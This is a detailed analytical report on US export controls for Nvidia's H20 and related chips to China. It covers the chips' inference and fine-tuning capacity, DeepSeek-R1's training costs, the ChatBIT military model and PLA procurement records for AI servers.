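Very long prompts still need many H20s. Four servers with a total of 32 chips took 44 seconds to process a prompt of a million tokens. Unlike the B300, the H20 cannot calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, so the engineers stored the parameters of the model's experts in 4-bit form and calculated at 8 bits. This saved memory but did not raise the chip's peak speed.

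### Inference as part of model development

When BIS set its thresholds, developers used inference mostly to serve customers. They now also use it to improve their models, so a chip like the H20 plays a larger part in development. In February 2024, before this change had gone far, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that inference already accounted for 40% of the use of the company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier.

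Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This lets them solve harder problems, but it takes many more tokens. At the single-user speeds calculated above, a reasoning chain of 10,000 tokens would take about three minutes on an H20 and three and a half on an H100. A company with too few chips for inference would have to shorten the reasoning or serve fewer people.

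Inference also produces synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from a version of R1, to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming without going through R1's full training.

The generation stage of reinforcement learning is a third use. A model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. When DeepSeek trained R1, it generated 16 answers to each question. Generation often takes longer than training on the answers, because the chips spend so much of that time reading memory. This is true even though generating a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, compared with about six for training on it.

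A developer can use H20s to generate answers and a smaller number of faster chips to adjust the model's parameters. The two groups of chips need to exchange only finished answers and, occasionally, updated parameters. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in a similar way, using contributors' machines around the world to generate the answers.

IFP used these developments to argue that the government should control inference chips as well as training chips. Its general point is sound, but the claim that the H20 is 20% faster does not apply to most of this work. Developers usually generate synthetic data and practice answers in large batches, and in Ant Group's tests with many requests, the H20 produced well under half as much as an H800 or H100. The H20 comes closer when answers are very long, because the stored context then limits how many requests a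 chip can handle at once.

### Sales, licences and bans

Nvidia sold about a million H20s to Chinese customers in 2024, according to Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI chip restrictions limit Nvidia H20 China exports*. Huawei shipped only 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which would have more than doubled China's stock.

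On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It then took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and for supplies it had agreed to buy.

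The government's stated concern was that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. But its bandwidth criteria applied to a chip whatever its buyer planned to do with it. Intel told its Chinese customers what they were, according to a Financial Times report that The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* relays. A chip needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

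- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB a second;
- input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB a second;
- a total of at least 1,700 GB a second for the two together.

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory limit. Its links to other chips and to the host computer have a combined bandwidth of about 1,028 GB a second, just below the limit for those links. The government could therefore restrict the H20 based on its memory bandwidth, without lowering the TPP threshold. The RTX 4090 D, which has twice the H20's TPP but a quarter of its memory bandwidth, would stay below all three limits. The government communicated the criteria to companies directly and did not add them to the published thresholds, although IFP and some members of Congress have proposed doing so.

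In July 2025 the government said it would allow H20 exports again. Former officials from both parties, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, asked Trump to reverse the decision (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*, 2025). In August the administration announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from these H20 sales. By the end of that month it had not put the arrangement into a regulation, according to Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief (Fortune, 2025).

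A few Chinese customers had obtained licences by then, but Nvidia had not yet sold them any H20s. Kress thought sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if political tensions eased. Sales came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's next earnings call.

By then the main obstacle to H20 sales was the Chinese government. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, it reportedly warned companies in August 2025 that the H20 might give the United States access to their data. Nvidia disputed this. Later that month Reuters reported that Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop producing the chip. In September China's internet regulator barred technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

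The H20 still needs a US licence. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* listed it with the faster H200 among the chips Nvidia could sell to vetted Chinese companies. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but did not give separate figures for each chip.

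On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H20s already in China continue to run, and in August LMSYS described the chip as "widely deployed".

### The dispute over restricting the H20

IFP argued for restricting H20 exports partly because manufacturing capacity was scarce. Nvidia could sell every advanced chip its suppliers could make, so each H20 used capacity that could have produced chips for American buyers. IFP also argued that Chinese companies had no adequate replacement. It put the inference performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60% of the H100's and expected parts shortages to limit its production.

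The argument about manufacturing capacity applies to chips that Nvidia has not yet made. Nvidia sold some finished H20s outside China, but the $4.5 billion charge suggests that few buyers there wanted them.

The argument about China's computing capacity is stronger, and it does not depend on the H20 being faster than the H100. At the generation rates that Ant Group, DeepSeek and LMSYS achieved, a million H20s would produce about as much text as 250,000 H100s or 380,000 H800s. Some opponents of the sales also worry that the Chinese military would use that capacity, since Chinese military bodies have asked for H20s.

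Nvidia replies that the controls could shut it out of China's data centres altogether. In its report to investors, Nvidia warned that its influence would weaken if developers built or ran the most popular open models on competitors' hardware. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the H20 sales, arguing that they would keep Huawei from gaining a huge market share.

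The two sides disagree mainly about how soon Huawei could take Nvidia's place. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire estimates that Huawei would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, even if it made 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate he uses. Even on his most generous assumptions, that figure falls to 2% by 2027. But he compares Huawei with Nvidia's total output, and matching the H20s alone would be much easier. If Huawei made the 400,000 chips in the public estimate, and each had 60% of the H100's performance, they would generate roughly as much text as a million H20s. Nvidia's warning is about the longer term, when Chinese developers who cannot buy its chips would adapt their software to Huawei's.

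Beijing's ban weakens Nvidia's argument, because permission from Washington did not guarantee Nvidia access to the Chinese market. McGuire thinks the Chinese government was almost certainly refusing the H20 in order to get better chips. Its approval of more than 400,000 H200s in January 2026 is consistent with this. Yet in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, so Beijing was also holding back the better chip.

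## Fine-tuning on a single server or a gaming card

Fine-tuning takes far less hardware than pretraining a model or serving it to many users. A server with eight H20s can update every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in about 11 hours. A gaming card of the kind Nvidia sells in China can adapt the same model in about four days, if the training texts are short. In both cases the developer needs a good open-weight model to start from. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which produces the best reasoning models, needs more than a single server.

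### Memory for updating every parameter

Updating every parameter takes about 16 bytes for each one, as in pretraining:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction calculated from the latest batch of text;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that rounding does not wipe out small corrections;
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which determine the size of each step.

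A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs 512 GB. Eight H20s have a total of 768 GB, which leaves 256 GB for the intermediate results of the calculation. Eight of the restricted H100s have 640 GB, which leaves only 128 GB.

Running the same model takes only 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Updating every parameter usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines.

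### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to each of the matrices that make up the model:

W′ = W + γBA

W is the original matrix, B and A are two much thinner matrices, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26 million parameters. At a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have about 164,000 parameters, 0.6% as many as W. A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity to learn.

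Rank-16 adapters on every layer of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, have about 134 million parameters. Only these parameters need the full 16 bytes each, or 2 GB in total. The unchanged model takes another 64 GB, bringing the total to about 66 GB, which fits on one H20.

QLoRA, which researchers at the University of Washington introduced in 2023, also compresses the unchanged parameters to 4 bits. The model then takes about 19 GB rather than the theoretical 16 GB, because the software keeps some layers at 16 bits and stores scaling factors for the rest. The adapters bring the total to 21 GB, which just fits on a 24 GB gaming card. The QLoRA paper reports training a 33-billion-parameter chatbot on one such card in less than 12 hours.

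The remaining 3 GB limit the length of the training texts. Even in a memory-saving setup, the software normally stores the input to each of the model's 64 layers for every token, which takes about 0.66 MB per token. Three gigabytes would hold these inputs for 4,500 tokens, but other working data reduces that to perhaps two or three thousand. A text of 32,768 tokens, the maximum DeepSeek used when it fine-tuned small reasoning models, would need 21 GB for these inputs alone. The software can move some of the data to the computer's main memory, but this slows training.

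### How long fine-tuning takes

The number of operations follows the same rule as in pretraining:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 100 million tokens ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations

At 40% of their rated speed, eight H20s perform about 4.7 × 10^14 operations a second, so they finish fine-tuning on a hundred million tokens in roughly 11 hours. That is as much text as several hundred books. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 170,000 times as many operations as this fine-tuning run.

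LoRA also reduces the arithmetic. Of the six operations per parameter in full fine-tuning, two process the text, two carry the error back through the layers, and two calculate the correction to each parameter. LoRA freezes the original parameters, so nearly all of the last two are unnecessary. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the Thinking Machines experiments, puts the computing needed at about 67% of full fine-tuning. On a small card, though, the software usually processes the text twice to save memory, which brings the total back to about six operations per parameter.

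| Method | Memory before intermediate results | Smallest suitable hardware | Time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating every parameter | 512 GB | Eight H20s | 11 hours |
| LoRA | 66 GB | One H20 | 90 hours |
| QLoRA | 21 GB | One RTX 4090 D | 90 hours or more |

The RTX 4090 D gaming card is no faster than the H20 at the arithmetic used in training, although its TPP is twice as high. Nvidia's gaming cards reach their rated 16-bit speed only when they also add up the products at 16 bits. Training normally requires more precise 32-bit sums, which limit the RTX 4090 D to about 147 trillion operations a second, compared with the H20's 148 trillion. TPP is based on the faster mode, so it overstates how well a gaming card trains.

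Several gaming cards can share the work. They lack the fast links of data-centre chips, but with LoRA they need to exchange only the adapters' gradients, about 270 megabytes per step for this model. Eight cards, each holding a compressed copy of the model, could cut the time from four days to around half a day.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Adapters can provide these savings without producing a worse model. Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, using ranks from 1 to 512 and one dataset each for instruction following and reasoning. With small and medium-sized datasets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and reached the same final error.

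Adapters matched full fine-tuning only under certain conditions. They fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity, and in some tests, processing a large batch of examples at each step worsened their results more than those of full fine-tuning. They also had to be attached to every layer. Many earlier projects had attached them only to the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to each other, and Thinking Machines found that this clearly hurt performance.

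Baseten (2025), which hosts AI models and has a commercial interest in fine-tuning, got a result similar to that of Thinking Machines on a practical task, writing up clinical notes. Its largest dataset had 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, or about 180 million tokens. At that size, adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while those of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

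LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their test scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the model's matrices with very different structures, so an adapted model could behave differently on tasks outside the test. LoRA also still lags full fine-tuning somewhat, though *LoFT* (Tastan et al.) reports a variant that substantially narrows the gap. For a team that wants a model to do one specialised job, ordinary adapters will usually be good enough.

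### Gaming cards just under 4,800

Nvidia has made three top-end gaming cards for China that fit under the TPP limit of 4,800 for chips outside data centres. The first was the RTX 4090 D, and its successor, the RTX 5090 D, went on sale in January 2025 with the same number of processing cores as the ordinary RTX 5090. Nvidia reduced only its AI computing speed, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*.

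That advertised figure applies to 4-bit numbers and is twice the dense speed, so the TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750. This matches the value in 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* and is 50 points below the limit.

The RTX 5090 D reads memory at 1,792 GB a second, above the 1,400 GB a second that the US government set as a criterion in April 2025, when it restricted the H20. Nvidia then reportedly halted deliveries (3DTested, *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China*). In August 2025 it released the RTX 5090 D V2, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB a second. The new bandwidth is 4% below the criterion, which suggests that Nvidia designed the card to stay under it.

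In *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, the Russian reviewer Воробьев (2026) found that the V2 runs games about 5% slower than the ordinary RTX 5090, and only at high resolutions. He concluded that the restrictions matter mainly for work with modern AI models. For fine-tuning, the loss of memory is more serious. A 32-billion-parameter model in QLoRA form leaves about 11 GB free on the older card but only 3 GB on the V2, so the longest text the V2 can train on is nearly three-quarters shorter.

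Owners can undo a cut of this kind. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documents Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from broken Nvidia cards and modify cards by hand. Some rebuild RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, and sell them. That would be enough to fine-tune the same model on texts of more than 32,000 tokens.

Both gamers and AI developers in China have bought the V2. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had added it to a list of banned goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Colorful, a Chinese maker of graphics cards, denied in June that there had ever been a ban and presented a new version of the card. The newspaper cited a document and two people with knowledge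 of the matter, and Colorful has a commercial interest in selling the card, so its denial does not settle whether there was a ban.

### Cheap reasoning models

Fine-tuning can improve a model's reasoning as well as teach it the vocabulary of a particular field. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere turned Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model called s1 by training it on just 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven chip-hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer.

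A team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a similar model, Sky-T1, the same month. The training used 17,000 examples, took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450. If H20s ran at the same percentage of their peak speed as the H100s, a server with eight of them would take about six hours to train s1 and a little over five days to train Sky-T1.

DeepSeek's own fine-tuning of smaller models was much larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a dataset of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About three-quarters of the examples are mathematics or programming problems. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times for each model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, one server of eight H20s would need about 20 days per pass, or 40 to 60 days in total. Eight such servers could finish all the passes in about a week.

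### What DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning cost

DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published the cost of this training in September 2025, in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

DeepSeek developed R1 from DeepSeek-V3's base model in three steps. It first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, using only reinforcement learning on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. It then used 5,000 chip-hours to create examples for fine-tuning. Finally, it trained R1 on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours. The three steps took 147,000 chip-hours in total, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

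DeepSeek's algorithm kept the hardware needs down. It rates each of the model's 16 answers to a question against the others in that group:

advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The older standard method also trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the scores, which takes a lot of extra memory and computing time. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest level of a mathematics test rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

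The $294,000 is a small part of what R1 cost. DeepSeek also spent about $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and the $294,000 excludes trial runs on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. But a team that downloads the finished base model avoids most of these costs, so the $294,000 is a fair guide to what it would pay for computing.

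The same work would take longer on H20s, by an amount that depends on the share of time spent generating answers. The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, but in the services compared earlier it generated text at 38% of the H800's rate. With 512 H20s, the work would take roughly one to two and a half months instead of 12 days. A single H20 server would need at least five years.

### ChatBIT

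In 2024, before any of these reasoning models existed, researchers linked to the Chinese military fine-tuned a much weaker American model. *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知* (张, 李 et al., 2024) describes the result, ChatBIT, which answers questions about military matters and analyses openly available intelligence. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the other four worked at universities in Beijing.

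The team wanted to reduce the false statements that general-purpose models made about military subjects. It collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had released in February 2023. It then compared the fine-tuned model with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same base model.

ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These metrics count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They do not measure whether the answer is true, so they only weakly support the team's conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. In any case, a model trained on military dialogues should sound more like a military reference text than a general chatbot does.

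Pomfret and Pang (2024) brought the project to wide attention with their Reuters article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. That figure seems to derive from a claim by Vicuna's developers, who actually said their model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang also call the base model Llama 2, which Meta released only in July 2023.

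Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or the computing power behind it, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put the model to use. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT started from a pretrained Llama model, and s1 later showed how much 1,000 good examples can change a strong model. But LLaMA-13B was not a strong model, and records gathered from the internet probably did not teach it military secrets.

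Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, took ChatBIT more seriously. He cites an example in which it correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. He also describes a simulation in which researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help plan the jamming of enemy radar and improved the system's score by 25% to 31%. These results suggest sustained military interest in open-weight models, but a selected example and a simulation don't show that the models were useful in operations.

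Fine-tuning ChatBIT may have needed only modest hardware. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, or a little over two hours on eight H20s. An RTX 4090 D could do it with QLoRA in less than a day. No plausible limit on the speed of each chip would have prevented the project. Meta's licence forbade military use, and Meta called the PLA's use unauthorised, but the company could do little to enforce its terms once anyone could download the model.

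### Where cheap fine-tuning stops

Every model described here gets most of its ability from pretraining done by someone else. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly as many as DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens adds less than a thousandth of a percent to that total. Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model, because it can only reinforce correct answers that the model already sometimes produces. According to DeepSeek's Nature supplement, V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which helped the base model generate plausible solutions.

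DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples. The reinforcement learning copy scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, and the fine-tuned copy scored 73%. Reinforcement learning probably also took more computing time. Each step used 512 answers, and if these averaged 8,000 tokens, the run would take a server of eight H20s at least eight months, compared with 40 to 60 days for the fine-tuning. A team with little hardware does better to copy the reasoning of a leading model, but it then stays behind the developers of such models and depends on them to keep making their models or outputs available.

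Small reinforcement-learning runs fit on one server. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, and rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to each attempt yielding only about one bit of information, whether the answer was right, so the run had at most 320,000 bits to store in an adapter with 3 million parameters. It predicts that adapters could reproduce even R1-Zero's training, which involved 5.3 million attempts. That would save memory, but the chips would still have to generate all the answers.

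Leading developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. R1's 147,000 chip-hours equaled about 5.5% of V3's pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company said that all training after pretraining equaled more than 10% of pretraining. The American company xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Runs of this size need large numbers of fast chips, as pretraining does.

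*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that rules based on the scale of pretraining, including the US chip controls, will lose force as developers find other ways to improve their models. The argument holds for fine-tuning published models, which requires hardware too cheap and common for a performance threshold to restrict. It applies less well to large-scale reinforcement learning, because a developer limited to H20s would need several times as many chips to keep up.

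## Chinese military purchases of AI servers

A military unit that wants to run or fine-tune an open-weight model, as the researchers behind ChatBIT did, needs only one or a few servers. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes notices inviting Chinese companies to bid to supply such servers. Some notices specify chips below the US thresholds, and others specify restricted chips. The notices show what PLA units want to buy, but rarely whether the chips arrived.

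### The records and who studied them

The broadest study is *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, which covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests from a larger collection using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They left most requests for chips to later studies, so their work shows more about what the PLA wants to use AI for than about the hardware it wants.

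In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick draw on thousands of PLA documents from three years, including hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware. They describe only a few of these requests in detail.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, counted the chips named in military and government procurement records by model. Its analyst John Costello reviewed more than 3,800 records from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 of them name a specific chip, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen's sample covers some of the same years as CSET's and probably includes many of the same notices, so adding the two counts would count some requests twice.

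The fourth study, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, was published in July 2026 by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. It found at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, but the buyers were universities and research institutes, not PLA units.

### Requests for chips below the thresholds

Some PLA buyers have asked for hardware far below any US limit. In December 2022, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university, issued a tender for 20 servers, each with one inference card with at least 24 GB of memory and a speed of at least 70 trillion operations a second. If these are 16-bit operations, the minimum speed corresponds to a TPP of 1,120.

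The servers had to come from official lists of products under domestic control, but NUDT exempted the inference card, so a supplier could have offered an American one. The university probably had a Chinese card in mind, since both minimum figures exactly match the specifications of Huawei's Atlas 300I Pro.

Other buyers specified export versions of Nvidia's chips. WireScreen found 70 records for the A800, all from the roughly twelve months in which the thresholds allowed its sale to China. In July 2025, the PLA requested a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think such a system could help model weapons, among many other tasks.

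### Eight H20s for DeepSeek-R1

Business Insider found the clearest request for H20s on the PLA's procurement portal in 2025. According to Neowin's summary of the report, *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, three requests called for at least eight H20s in a system that could run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Okoth's *PLA documents reveal China attempted to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* dates three requests for DeepSeek servers to April 2025 but attributes the H20s to only one of them. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 that month, although the chip remained below the thresholds.

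Eight is the smallest number of H20s that fits the model comfortably. DeepSeek published R1 in 8-bit form, so each parameter takes one byte:

- The model needs 671 billion × 1 byte = 671 GB.
- Eight H20s hold 8 × 96 GB = 768 GB.
- This leaves 97 GB, or about 12 GB on each chip.

One server of permitted chips is enough for this job. A server with eight of the faster, restricted H100s holds only 640 GB, 31 GB less than the model needs, so a unit with H100s would have to buy a second server or compress the model further.

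The remaining 12 GB per chip must hold the stored context of every request and other working data. R1 uses about 70 kilobytes per token for this context, which is unusually little. If the other data takes 5 GB, each chip has room for about 100,000 tokens. In the simplest arrangement, the server could handle about a dozen requests of 8,000 tokens at once. That would be enough for a staff office or a small research group, but not for thousands of users.

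At IFP's price of roughly $12,000 per H20, the eight chips would cost about $96,000. A unit could use less hardware if it accepted a smaller model. Business Insider found another request for four RTX 6000 cards, which are restricted, for a decision-support system that would also run DeepSeek. If this means the 48 GB card of 2022, the four cards hold 192 GB, which is far too little for the full R1 but enough for the 70-billion-parameter version, which takes 140 GB at 16 bits.

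### Requests for restricted chips

WireScreen counted 177 records that name the A100, 58 that name the H100 and 17 that name the H800. Some of these requests were for chips that were still legal to sell to China, since the sample begins in 2019 and Nvidia could ship the A100 there until the autumn of 2022. But PLA buyers kept asking for all three chips after the United States restricted them, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

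*China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes two further notices from the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The first, from July 2024, was for servers with four H100s, and the second, from January 2025, included a server with eight. In the second notice, the department asked for genuine licensed products, although Nvidia could not legally supply them.

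The table groups requests by whether the chips were above or below the thresholds at the time. Sales of chips below the thresholds could still need a licence for other reasons, especially when the buyer was military.

| Date | Hardware requested | Intended use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | | | |
| December 2022 | 20 servers, each with one small inference card | Data analysis and AI development | NUDT tender |
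| April 2025 | At least eight H20s | Running DeepSeek-R1 | Neowin, Okoth |
| July 2025 | A server with H20s | Simulation | McFaul and Bresnick |
| **Either** | | | |
| July 2024 | Rented time on V100s or A100s | Supercomputing | McFaul and Bresnick |
| **Restricted** | | | |
| January 2024 | Four servers with A100s | Password cracking | The New York Times |
| July 2024 | Servers with four H100s | Training large models | Burgiss |
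| January 2025 | A server with eight H100s | AI computing | Burgiss |
| April 2025 | Four RTX 6000 cards | Decision support | Okoth |
| May 2025 | 16 H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |

A supplier could have met the request for V100s or A100s using only permitted chips, because the V100 falls outside both tiers of the 2023 test. But McFaul and Bresnick present the request as an attempt to get access to controlled hardware through a cloud provider.

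The 16 H100s look more like equipment for training. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Running both at 16 bits takes only about 204 GB, which would fit on three H20s. Updating every parameter of the larger model takes about 1,120 GB, close to the 1,280 GB that 16 H100s have. Sixteen H20s would also have enough memory, but training would take nearly seven times as long.

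### What the units want to do

Many of the PLA's requests are for office and intelligence work that language models already do for civilian users. In August 2025, one unit requested a system based on a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key information from texts, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles.

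Probasco and colleagues found many requests for decision-support software, which combines information from many sources and helps officers plan. Some systems would collect news and social media posts to forecast political events, while others would help allocate resources or identify targets. The researchers think the PLA is particularly interested in such systems because its leaders doubt its officers' judgement.

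Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the projects were experiments and prototypes. They found no major weapons systems among the documents and could not tell which projects had produced anything that worked.

Translation, document analysis and question answering are inference tasks that a server like the one for R1 handles well. Many computer-vision systems need even less computing power. Bresnick (2026) accepts in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that these systems don't necessarily require advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not hold back all of the PLA's AI plans.

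The H20 is less suited to physical simulation, which often requires 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia reduced the H20's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations a second, compared with 34 trillion for the H100. The V100, a permitted chip from 2017, reaches nearly 8 trillion, so it is much better than the H20 for this kind of work.

### Universities with military ties

The 56 chips that C4ADS identified cost 11.9 million yuan, or about $30,000 each. According to C4ADS, universities use their academic status to justify imports and often hide the chips in large orders for many products. But the uses stated in its examples are civilian, such as a medical AI platform and the remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS infers a military connection from the institutions' other ties, though it says that Peking University, for example, has only indirect ties to the defence industry.

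Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the US Entity List since 2001. Its management school bought two Nvidia H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* cites a September notice under which the university's cybersecurity school bought two more.

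Renting is far cheaper than buying. In January 2026, the same cybersecurity school signed two contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each for seven months. Each server cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the management school paid to buy a single chip.

The rented servers were for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each contract covers eight chips for a total of about 41,000 chip-hours, more than a quarter of what DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1. That is a substantial amount of computing for one university department.

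### Tenders, contracts and deliveries

A tender shows what a buyer wants and an award shows which supplier won the bid, but neither proves delivery. WireScreen's announcement says that the PLA has been "acquiring" the chips, and Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But the newspaper notes that the records do not document final delivery, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* says they do not indicate whether controlled items reached the military.

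The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, part of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, could not complete several tenders for American chips after the 2022 and 2023 export controls and had to reissue them in another form. Costello found that military buyers took about a year to adapt. They lowered some technical requirements and brought in new suppliers, including shell companies. Many also asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, which made the orders look like domestic purchases.

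An award is better evidence than a tender because, as Reuters points out, Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Many of the winning suppliers therefore probably had access to the chips, but a supplier can still fail to deliver, or deliver something else.

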